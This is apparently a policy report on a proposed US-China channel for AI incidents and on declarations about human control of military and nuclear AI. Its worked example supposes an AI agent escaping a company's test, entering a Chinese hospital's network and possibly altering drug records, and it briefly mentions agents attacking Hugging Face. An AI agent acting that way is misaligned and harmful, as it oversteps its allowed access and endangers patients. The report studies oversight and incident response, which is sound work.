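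Both sides are partly right. A hotline helps when two governments misunderstand each other and want to end the crisis. It does little when one objects to something the other did deliberately, as Beijing did over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the shooting down of its balloon. Americans who argue for more hotlines tend to treat every crisis as a misunderstanding.

### When someone answered

In the two clearest successes, the caller gave information about its own forces, which the recipient had reason to fear. Kosygin needed to know where American forces were going, Beijing wanted to know whether an attack was coming, and neither had to concede anything by listening.

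Routine contacts worked when officers had authority to deal with small problems themselves. Written messages also helped, because they gave leaders on the first Moscow hotline time to consult. Freeman and McFarland think a text link might suit China's hierarchy better than a phone call. They also like Ruhl's idea of letting the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying, so a junior official could confirm its arrival without committing Beijing to anything.

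An American warning about a stray craft near China's coast would meet only some of these conditions. Beijing might want to know that nobody had ordered the craft there, but it would object to American craft operating in the area at all. A warning about a break-in or a stolen model would be more likely to work, because the recipient could use the information straight away. No minister would need to call back, as long as someone in Beijing read the message and could pass it on.

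## How an AI incident channel between two governments would work

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel, and each government announced it in a single sentence. Neither said who would answer an alert, how serious an event must be to warrant one, or how quickly the other side should reply. Researchers have suggested answers, and it is easiest to see which ones matter by following one notice from a company's engineers to the people whose machines are in danger.

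### The talks since 2023

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the US State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, described the outcome as very limited consensus and no agreement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) called the results modest.

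According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the Geneva talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington saw them as a specialised way to manage risk. A government that values a channel mainly as a sign of good relations will be tempted to close it when relations worsen, which is when a rival's warning would be most useful.

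In August 2024 China and the United States planned a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on* (2024), but the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to who staffed the channel.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Bessent said meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. But Quartz (2026) reported that in late July neither side had settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One of its sources said China needed another month of internal consultation to decide which ministries to send. If choosing delegates takes a month in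 calm times, governments should not expect to be able to choose who answers alerts once an emergency has begun.

The talks finally took place in September, led by trade negotiators. China's Commerce Ministry said they were part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

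### What the two governments agreed

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the U.S. and Chinese announcements. On 25 September, the White House wrote that the two countries had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, with "AI" instead of "SI". The White House also promised another exchange of views "by" November, while Beijing promised one "in" November.

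These differences are small. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, without adopting it. Both governments have told their own public that the channel will exist, and that agreement matters more than the differences.

Neither text covers how the channel will operate, which agencies will run it or which incidents call for its use, as Arab48 noted in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). There is also no starting date and no list of what each side should disclose, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Before the summit, Bessent had given some idea of the scope by mentioning uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

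He gave a few more details on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He also described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, but did not define "serious" in the published extracts. EconoTimes pointed out that China's summary of the planned talks listed none of these topics.

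Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the meeting as warm, with disputes over AI chips in the background. Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, and Bessent described an understanding about military AI that appears in no written statement. None of the accounts cited here reports progress on the channel's threshold, operator or response time.

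United Daily News wrote that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI talks, but it is unclear whether they met. Its story ran before that date, and on 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the talks as due that month. As of early December 2026, the channel had been publicly promised, but there was no published procedure for it and no known message sent through it.

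### Three designs

Ruhl's 2024 proposal is the most ambitious. He wanted an AI hotline for civilian and military systems, either as a new line or through an explicit agreement to discuss AI on existing ones. He also proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", modelled on the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. That agreement required each side to tell the other immediately about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war, and to do everything it could to make its own weapon safe. An AI version could copy both duties, so a government that sent a warning would also have to make the developer stop its agent.

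Ruhl suggested that, besides reporting accidents, the governments give advance notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, as the 1971 agreement required for some missile launches. In 2024, his proposal could rely on an executive order that required American companies to report large training runs to their own government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the US government would now be promising China information that it has no general right to collect.

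Elmgren and Koh propose a much narrower notification channel. It would carry factual, technical information about events that threaten both countries, such as malfunctions, theft by a third party and misuse by non-state groups. Other channels would deal with hostile acts by a government. Its use would be voluntary and would give neither side an advantage. They propose three tiers of use but do not say what would trigger each one. They base the tiers on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to it, so the tiers probably range from routine exchange to joint action.

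Godek and Elmgren later proposed a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, with a format taken from the maritime consultations between the two militaries. Its members would notify each other of incidents, agree on definitions, share information routinely and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives would sit in subgroups under a coordinating group.

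| | Ruhl | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | September 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Hotline plus an accidents agreement | Voluntary notification channel | Standing dialogue that also sets up notification | Dialogue plus a channel |
| Scope | Civilian and military AI | Technical incidents that threaten both sides | Civilian and military, in separate subgroups | "AI incidents", undefined |
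| Host | Open; could use existing hotlines | Foreign ministries with technical agencies | Appointed representatives above several agencies | Not stated; trade negotiators ran the first talks |
| Use between emergencies | Builds a habit of using hotlines | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Regular meetings and reviews | Another exchange promised for November |

The designs are more compatible than they look in the table. Elmgren and Koh's channel could provide the dialogue's night-time contact, and Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing defence lines for military AI that operates in the physical world.

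### Following one notice

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent one Saturday when the agent escapes the test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a similar example to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The first message has to come from the company. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The company should also call the hospital, but the person who answers may not understand the caller or may think the call is a scam, and what the company says does not commit the American government.

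An officer in Washington then decides whether the event crosses the threshold. An incident at one hospital might not call for the large-scale response in Elmgren and Koh's definition. Chan suggests a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, which would exclude an agent that only read the hospital's files. Triolo's likely trigger is much lower, since any unauthorised entry by an agent into computers in the other country would count.

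Triolo's threshold is the best one for a technical desk, because an officer can apply it within minutes without predicting the damage. A higher threshold makes sense for alerting a president. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

The officer's draft might read:

> This is notice 1 from the Washington duty desk to the Beijing duty desk, sent Saturday at 11:15 UTC. Please acknowledge receipt. At about 02:00 UTC today, an AI agent that an American company was testing entered the network of the hospital named in the annex. The company stopped the agent at 08:15 UTC. Its records so far contain no instruction to enter the hospital's systems. The agent may have left programs running on the machines listed in the annex, which also lists the internet addresses the agent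 used. It may also have changed drug-dispensing records, so staff should check these against paper copies. We do not yet know how the agent got in or whether it copied patient data. We will write again by 17:15 UTC. An engineer who speaks Mandarin is available on the number below.

| Part of the notice | What the sender would fear | What the receiver could do |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital and the time of entry | Admitting that an American system broke into a Chinese one | Call the hospital and search its logs from 02:00 |
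| No instruction to enter | Beijing won't believe it, or later evidence contradicts it | Avoid treating the break-in as an American attack while checking |
| Machines and addresses | Exposing part of the company's network | Disconnect the machines, block the addresses, look for the same traces elsewhere |
| Drug-dispensing records | Liability if a patient has come to harm | Return to paper records and recheck recent doses |
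| What remains unknown | Looking incompetent | Investigate those points from the hospital's side |

The officer has left out the company's name, the model and how the agent escaped from its test. Chinese officials would probably guess the company within a day. Leaving out the other details does the hospital little harm in the first hours, unless the agent used a software flaw that is common in Chinese hospitals. In that case, the company could describe the flaw to the software's maker, as OpenAI did with JFrog in July.

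The officer has also avoided saying that no American agency took part. Beijing would want that assurance more than anything else in the message, but it would take the longest to clear, because the desk would have to ask intelligence agencies about their operations in Chinese networks. If the desk gave the assurance in some notices but not others, Beijing could draw conclusions from each omission. It is safer to limit the notice to what the company's records show and let the White House decide separately whether to add a denial.

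A written message suits this kind of notice because a list of internet addresses is hard to dictate over the phone. Washington could send English and Chinese versions together, and the addresses would need no translation.

The desk in Beijing must then check that the message is genuine, because a criminal could fake a government notice to trick a hospital into disconnecting its own machines. The two desks could exchange digital keys in person beforehand and sign every message with them, and the recipient could call back on a number it already had. A monthly test would show whether the keys and the number still worked.

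Beijing's duty officer only has to acknowledge receipt, but reaching the hospital on a Saturday evening is harder. If the hospital has already reported serious damage to its own authorities, as Chinese rules may require within hours, officials will know about the intruder but not where it came from. If reaching the hospital takes another hour, it gets the warning at about 12:15 UTC, four hours after the company stopped the agent and a little over ten hours after the break-in. The drug records would have been unreliable all that time. By comparison, Services Australia waited 83 days.

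Engineers from the two sides would talk next. The hospital's staff would want to know which files the agent had opened, and the company would need the hospital's logs to find out whether any of its programs were still running. Diplomats would have to keep this conversation separate from disputes over blame and compensation, because otherwise lawyers would soon stop the engineers from talking.

Weeks later, the two governments would review what happened. This is the fourth job of Godek and Elmgren's dialogue, and it could produce an incident record that other developers could learn from. The review should also record how long each step of the notice took, so that the governments can find and shorten delays.

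### Who should run it

The channel's present host, the trade teams, has one advantage. A commentary from Fudan University, citing Reuters, argues that the teams offer a relatively frequent and stable channel after several rounds of talks. It also expects AI talks held this way to lean towards trade questions and export controls. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to good relations. If the channel stays with the trade negotiators, a tariff dispute could halt it.

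Elmgren and Koh would rather put the State Department in charge, with CAISI providing the technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American side of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. An AI centre could also have a diplomat as director, with a CAISI official as deputy. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and oversees security checks on models before release. The CAC is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh suggest it should take part as a state body.

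That arrangement looks better for a night-time alert, though CAISI is now a weak partner. Bessent and He could keep the political dialogue while an office that already works around the clock handles notices, since the two jobs need different people.

Keeping the first version civilian is also sensible, because a warning about a hospital then wouldn't depend on military contacts, which disputes often interrupt. A civilian channel wouldn't cover Ruhl's stray craft, which the defence line and the maritime talks are better suited to handle. It would also carry little information if, as in Ruhl's second scenario, China discovered that another country's AI was amassing resources on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. China might know about that only through spying, and might not want to explain how it knew.

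Regular use matters more than the exact choice of ministry. Experts who spoke to VOA would consider the next meeting a success if officials simply exchanged information on recent incidents, safety practices and risk assessments. Brookings would leave release restrictions and red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust, while the Caixin article proposes requirements for developers before they release a system as the next topic. Talks on such rules are worthwhile, but governments need not wait for them to set up a desk that warns hospitals.

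### Objections

The two governments have no shared definition of an AI incident. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes summarises, argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. He is right that the gap is dangerous, but officials can open the line before they agree on a definition. They could start with a few examples and let either side report anything else. A text from Tsinghua University suggests starting with misuse by non-state groups and proposes confidence-building measures for AI-enabled cyber incidents. Officials could use the Medicare break-in as a test case, since neither government was at fault.

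A harder problem is that a government could lie. It might describe an operation by its own hackers as an accident, or blame a runaway AI agent for a theft it had ordered. The recipient can quickly check whether the addresses listed in a notice appear in the hospital's logs, and blocking them helps whatever the sender's motive. The claim that nobody gave the order is much harder to check, because the sender controls the evidence. A few accurate notices would make the next one more believable, but a government could also use that trust to pass off an important lie. Beijing and Washington should therefore use the technical details at once and treat the explanation as unproven.

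A government may distrust even an honest notice from the other. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, according to Frudd, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only four months earlier. An American officer who shared Bessent's view might well dismiss a Chinese claim that an incident was an accident.

Intelligence agencies have reasons to dislike the channel too. A notice can reveal what the sender can detect, and the recipient's questions can reveal how well its defences work. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. The hospital notice fits that description reasonably well. A notice about a stolen model would be much riskier, because a useful description of what the model can do would also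 interest the Chinese military.

Elmgren and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will ask for something in return, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They argue that neither government will bargain over a channel that both think they need, and they point to growing official concern in both countries. In China, the 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". In the United States, the release of Anthropic's Mythos model to a limited group led to an executive order on oversight of the most capable models.

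Even if both sides fear an accident, each may believe that the other fears it more and demand a concession in exchange for the channel. The September texts mention no such concession, but the risk is greater now that the same negotiators handle tariffs, chips and AI. Washington could reduce it by refusing to treat the channel as a favour, and by sending its own notices even if Beijing has sent none.

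The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises the United States to talk with China without signing an agreement. Trump seemed to hold a similar view before the September summit, when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. An incident channel is still possible because it can work without a treaty. It does need a written procedure, because duty officers cannot rely on their leaders' memories of a conversation. Ten pages of contacts, message formats and examples would be enough, and neither president would have to sign them.

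Other countries have a stronger complaint. None of the victims publicly named in the main cases of 2026 was Chinese, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia or Hugging Face. Elmgren and Koh prefer two parties because a small group is easier to coordinate, and would let others join later. That is a fair reason to begin with the two countries most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But in an ordinary week, a break-in at an ally's hospital is more likely than such a mistake, and the United States could offer its allies the same notice form and duty desk at almost no extra cost.

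### What the channel would change

In the break-in, Beijing would learn through the channel that an American company has found no order in its records, which it could not easily find out otherwise. The hospital would also get a list of machines to disconnect. Both depend on the company telling Washington promptly. If a model were stolen, the same desk could pass on signs of the thieves' activity.

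The September agreement does not guarantee a timely warning, because it sets no response time. A simple rule would require the receiving desk to acknowledge a warning within 15 minutes and pass it to the threatened organisation within an hour. The two desks could practise this before they agree on much else.

The hardest of the five questions is whether the channel would work when relations are bad. A civilian desk that exchanges short technical messages has a better chance than a phone line between defence ministers, because nobody needs the leadership's approval to acknowledge a list of internet addresses. It could still stop working if Beijing or Washington cut all contact to punish the other.

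The agreement carries no penalty for staying silent, but a government would have more to lose by ignoring a notice than by failing to send one. Ignoring a notice would leave its own hospital in danger, which gives Beijing a better reason to read this message than it had to take Austin's call about the balloon. A government that failed to send a notice would lose nothing until someone found out, as happened to OpenAI in the Medicare case. For AI incidents, the risk that nobody sends a notice is therefore greater than the risk that Beijing doesn't answer.

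## Declarations on AI in military command

A declaration is easier to prepare than an incident channel, which needs message formats and round-the-clock staff, because leaders only have to agree on a sentence. Governments have issued several declarations about AI in military command since 2022. Some cover only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, while others also cover the systems used to inform that decision.

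### What governments have declared

The United States, Britain and France made the widest early promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and analysis that a leader sees before deciding.

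The US State Department repeated the promise in the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023. It dropped the nuclear sentence from the final version, published that November. The remaining ten measures include rigorous testing, training for users, oversight by senior officials, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

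The launch took place at the first REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summit, part of a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, backed a short call to action there. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer Blueprint for Action, which restored the wording about informing and executing nuclear decisions. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments attending backed the closing document, and the United States and China did not.

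Biden and Xi made a narrower statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. China's official summary echoed the point about human control, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

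In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went much further, demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, according to a United Nations account of the session. The Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). India said in October 2026 that it supports "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). That principle, like the one affirmed in Lima, covers the decision to use nuclear weapons rather than the whole command system.

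The Assembly also voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for a milder resolution that set up informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. The United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing it. A year earlier, only Russia and North Korea voted against a text on the same subject in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the United Nations. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

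The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not agreed on any text about AI this year. Their review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

| Text | What humans should control | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | The three governments |
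| Political Declaration, November 2023 | No nuclear sentence; measures on testing, training and oversight | 58 states by late 2024; not China or Russia |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | The same nuclear actions as in the 2022 paper | About 60 states; the US but not China |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The US and China |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | 118 states; no nuclear-armed state |
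| A Coruña document, February 2026 | Responsibility for AI-powered weapons | 35 states; neither the US nor China |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions", by Bessent's account | The US and China, in no written statement |

### The Shenzhen talks

Trump, Xi and Putin did not mention AI in the joint declaration they issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In the last of its four points, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks (Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

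Trump and Xi discussed AI in their separate meeting. The next day, Bessent described their agreement in three different ways in one interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), citing Reuters. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

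These promises rule out different things. Suppose a general orders an attack by a swarm of drones, and the drones then pick their own targets. The general has kept the last promise, because a human launched the operation. He has broken the one about "any military decisions", because the drones made military decisions without a human. Whether he has broken the remaining promise depends on what counts as a major action.

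Xinhua's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is even vaguer, since "under human control" could refer to chatbots as well as missiles. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how their understanding will work.

### Advice short of the decision

Before a president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, sensors scan for launches, software identifies which signals are missiles, analysts judge whether the warning is real, and officers prepare a short list of options. A promise to keep humans in control of the decision itself covers only the last step.

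People have prevented disasters at the earlier steps too. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he judged the warning false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. If an AI system had replaced Petrov and passed the warning up as confirmed, the Soviet leaders would still have controlled the launch decision, but they would have made it with worse information and perhaps ten minutes to think.

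The American analyst's chatbot caused the same kind of trouble when it mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear material. As far as anyone has reported, humans ordered the aircraft to intercept the ship, so they complied with every sentence in the table about decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He adds that China's military wants AI partly so that it can act faster than its opponents. Speed makes the problem worse, because a commander who stops to check the machine's recommendations loses that advantage.

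A person can also be present but have almost no influence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had authority over the weapons, but they had very little time to decide, and the system had mistaken the aircraft for missiles.

It also matters which humans make the decision. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for use if an attack had killed its leaders. Former officers have said that sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions and that, if contact with the leadership had also been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker would receive the authority to launch. Humans would make the decision, so Perimeter arguably fits the Biden–Xi wording, but most people who heard that wording probably weren't imagining a few officers relying on a computer's assessment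 that Moscow had been destroyed.

A more useful text would specify at least whether AI may rank the options, whether the person deciding can see the underlying data, how long that person has to decide, and how senior they must be.

### Why outsiders cannot check

Satellites can count missile silos, and inspectors can look inside a warhead's container. Software is much harder to inspect. A command centre that uses AI to filter warnings looks the same in satellite images as one that doesn't, and technicians can replace the software the day after an inspection.

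Nuclear command systems are also among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because understanding them makes it easier to disable them. No government will show a rival how its warning software works so that the rival can verify a declaration. Speaking in September about sharing AI with China in general, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

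Even with full access to the code, inspectors could not tell whether humans are in control, because that depends partly on habit. They would also need to know how often officers overrule the system and how doing so affects their careers. Exercises might reveal some of this, but no peacetime exercise puts a president under the pressure of a real attack warning.

Governments can still publish indirect evidence. They can release doctrine, pass laws that their legislatures oversee, and describe physical safeguards, such as the American rule that at least two people must act together to launch a missile. A rival would learn something about the end of the decision process but very little about the advice that comes before it.

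### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists and political scientists who study signalling ask whether a statement that no one can check is worth anything. A signal is an act that reveals something about the sender that others can't observe directly. Talk is "cheap" when an insincere speaker could say the same words as easily as a sincere one.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 60% chance that China really keeps humans in charge of its warning systems. Call this probability *p*. Let *r* be the chance that a restrained government would make the declaration, and *u* the chance that an unrestrained one would. After hearing the declaration, the official should believe that China is restrained with probability

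*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

If a restrained government would certainly make the declaration and an unrestrained one would make it 95% of the time, the official's confidence that the government is restrained rises from 60% to about 61%. If an unrestrained government had so much to lose by making the declaration that it would do so only 10% of the time, confidence would rise to about 94%. These numbers are invented, but they show why what an insincere government would lose by making a declaration matters more than how solemn the words are.

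The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink costs by spending money now on something it would buy only if it meant what it said. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. For military AI, it could sink costs by buying a second, separate warning system to check the first, and tie its hands with a law that its courts and legislature would enforce.

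A public promise constrains a government only if others can detect a breach. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to test missiles that destroy satellites in orbit. Several countries track space debris, so they would detect a test within hours and the United States would be embarrassed. If it promised not to let an AI system decide which missile warnings to discard, and then secretly did so, nobody abroad would know and it would face no consequences.

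Cheap talk can still help when two sides want much the same thing. Two people who meet in a doorway, for example, can avoid a collision if one of them says "after you". Neither the United States nor China wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. But each would like its rival to be slower and more cautious than itself, so each has some reason to overstate its own restraint.

Refusing to make an easy declaration can be more informative than making one, as long as the government has no other reason to refuse. The American votes at the UN in 2025 are weak evidence about American nuclear plans because the administration objects to international control of AI in general.

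### Have declarations changed anything?

In the United States, military policy has mostly shaped declarations, though supporters argue that declarations shape what armies buy and how they train. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons since 2012, and updated that directive in January 2023, a month before the State Department launched its Political Declaration. The declaration was a version of existing American policy, and may have been a useful template for countries without one. Endorsing governments met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups to compare practice, but there is no well-known case of one cancelling a weapon or rewriting a doctrine as a result.

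If the Biden–Xi statement had any effect, the best candidate is a provision in the annual US defence law enacted five weeks later, in December 2024. The provision makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But Ted Lieu and other members of Congress had proposed a stricter ban on nuclear launches by AI in April 2023, so the idea did not come from the Lima statement.

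Funding has shifted towards more autonomy. On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. This doesn't contradict Bessent's account, since people can command drones. But nothing public indicates that Trump followed the Shenzhen understanding with an order to the Pentagon. A president's statement alone gives a rival little assurance, but he could make it binding on his own armed forces by issuing an order.

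Some declarations have led to cuts in arsenals. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and cancel several weapons programmes. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts within days. The two countries did this without a treaty or inspections. The announcements worked because each leader named specific weapons and gave orders about them, and because both wanted to get rid of them quickly as the Soviet Union fell apart. American officials later accused Russia of not completing its cuts.

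Declarations also give officials a standard to cite. The line about nuclear war in the Shenzhen text comes from Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 meeting in Geneva, and governments have used it ever since to criticize each other. It is much less clear that the line restrains anyone. Russia repeated it with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council in January 2022, then invaded Ukraine the next month and put its nuclear forces on heightened alert.

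The best argument that a one-sentence declaration can lead to further agreements is that Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987, though they were already negotiating. Asia Financial noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether the Biden–Xi statement would lead to further talks, and for two years it produced nothing visible on nuclear command. The Shenzhen understanding covers more military decisions, but in a weaker form. The REAIM summits have lost supporters since 2024. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian commentary, describes the UN resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

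### The case against them

The mildest objection is that declarations only commit states to what they would do anyway. No leader is likely to give a machine the power to destroy his own country, and China's Communist Party guards its control of nuclear weapons more closely than almost anything else. This is largely true of the final decision today, but it may not remain true, because a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has a reason to automate, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. A sceptical general might then be able to cite an earlier public promise.

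A more serious danger is false reassurance. The Soviet Union renounced biological weapons under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but because the treaty had no inspections, it was able to build a huge secret programme while a member, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Many American officials had assumed that the problem was largely solved. A declaration on AI could mislead people without anyone lying, if Beijing took Bessent's "any military decisions" literally while the Pentagon worked from the narrower version about launching major operations. It could also falsely reassure the government that made it, if a ministry came to treat an officer's signature on a machine's recommendation as proof of human control.

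Critics also worry that declarations displace stronger steps, which is hard to prove because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. The Shenzhen declaration seems unlikely to have displaced talks on nuclear arms reductions, since Trump wanted them but China had consistently rejected them, according to The Korea Times. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the leaders' sentence on nuclear war positive but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy".

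The worry is better founded for AI. Bessent counted the human-control understanding among the trip's main achievements, while the incident channel still had no named operator. Leaders have limited time, and a one-sentence statement is an easy success to announce. Senator Mark Kelly's two June 2026 bills on human judgment and skills in military AI had still not passed Congress in November. Opponents of the bills could now argue that the presidents have already dealt with the matter, though nobody seems to have made that argument yet.

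### Rules for autonomous craft

An operational rule specifies what a crew or machine should do in a particular situation. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. It would set expectations for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near other countries' forces. Horowitz later worked at the Pentagon while it was helping to develop the Political Declaration, so supporting operational rules doesn't have to mean opposing declarations.

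Such an agreement could work like this for Ruhl's stray craft in the South China Sea:

1. When the craft loses contact with its operators, a simple timer, separate from its AI, makes it slow down, turn away from the nearest coast and hold its fire.
2. It broadcasts an agreed signal meaning that it has lost contact, on a frequency that Chinese ships monitor.
3. Chinese crews keep an agreed distance and report its position.
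4. The American operators confirm the loss of contact over the military line and say where they expect the craft to go.
5. Whoever recovers the craft returns it within a fixed number of days, and the two navies discuss the episode at their next meeting.

The timer matters because a faulty AI system can't be relied on to notice that it is faulty. The rules cover how the craft moves and signals, so nobody needs to agree on a definition of AI. The other side can also see whether the craft complied. A captain who films an American drone ignoring the lost-contact rule can present the footage at the annual review, but there is no similar way to observe a warning system deferring to software.

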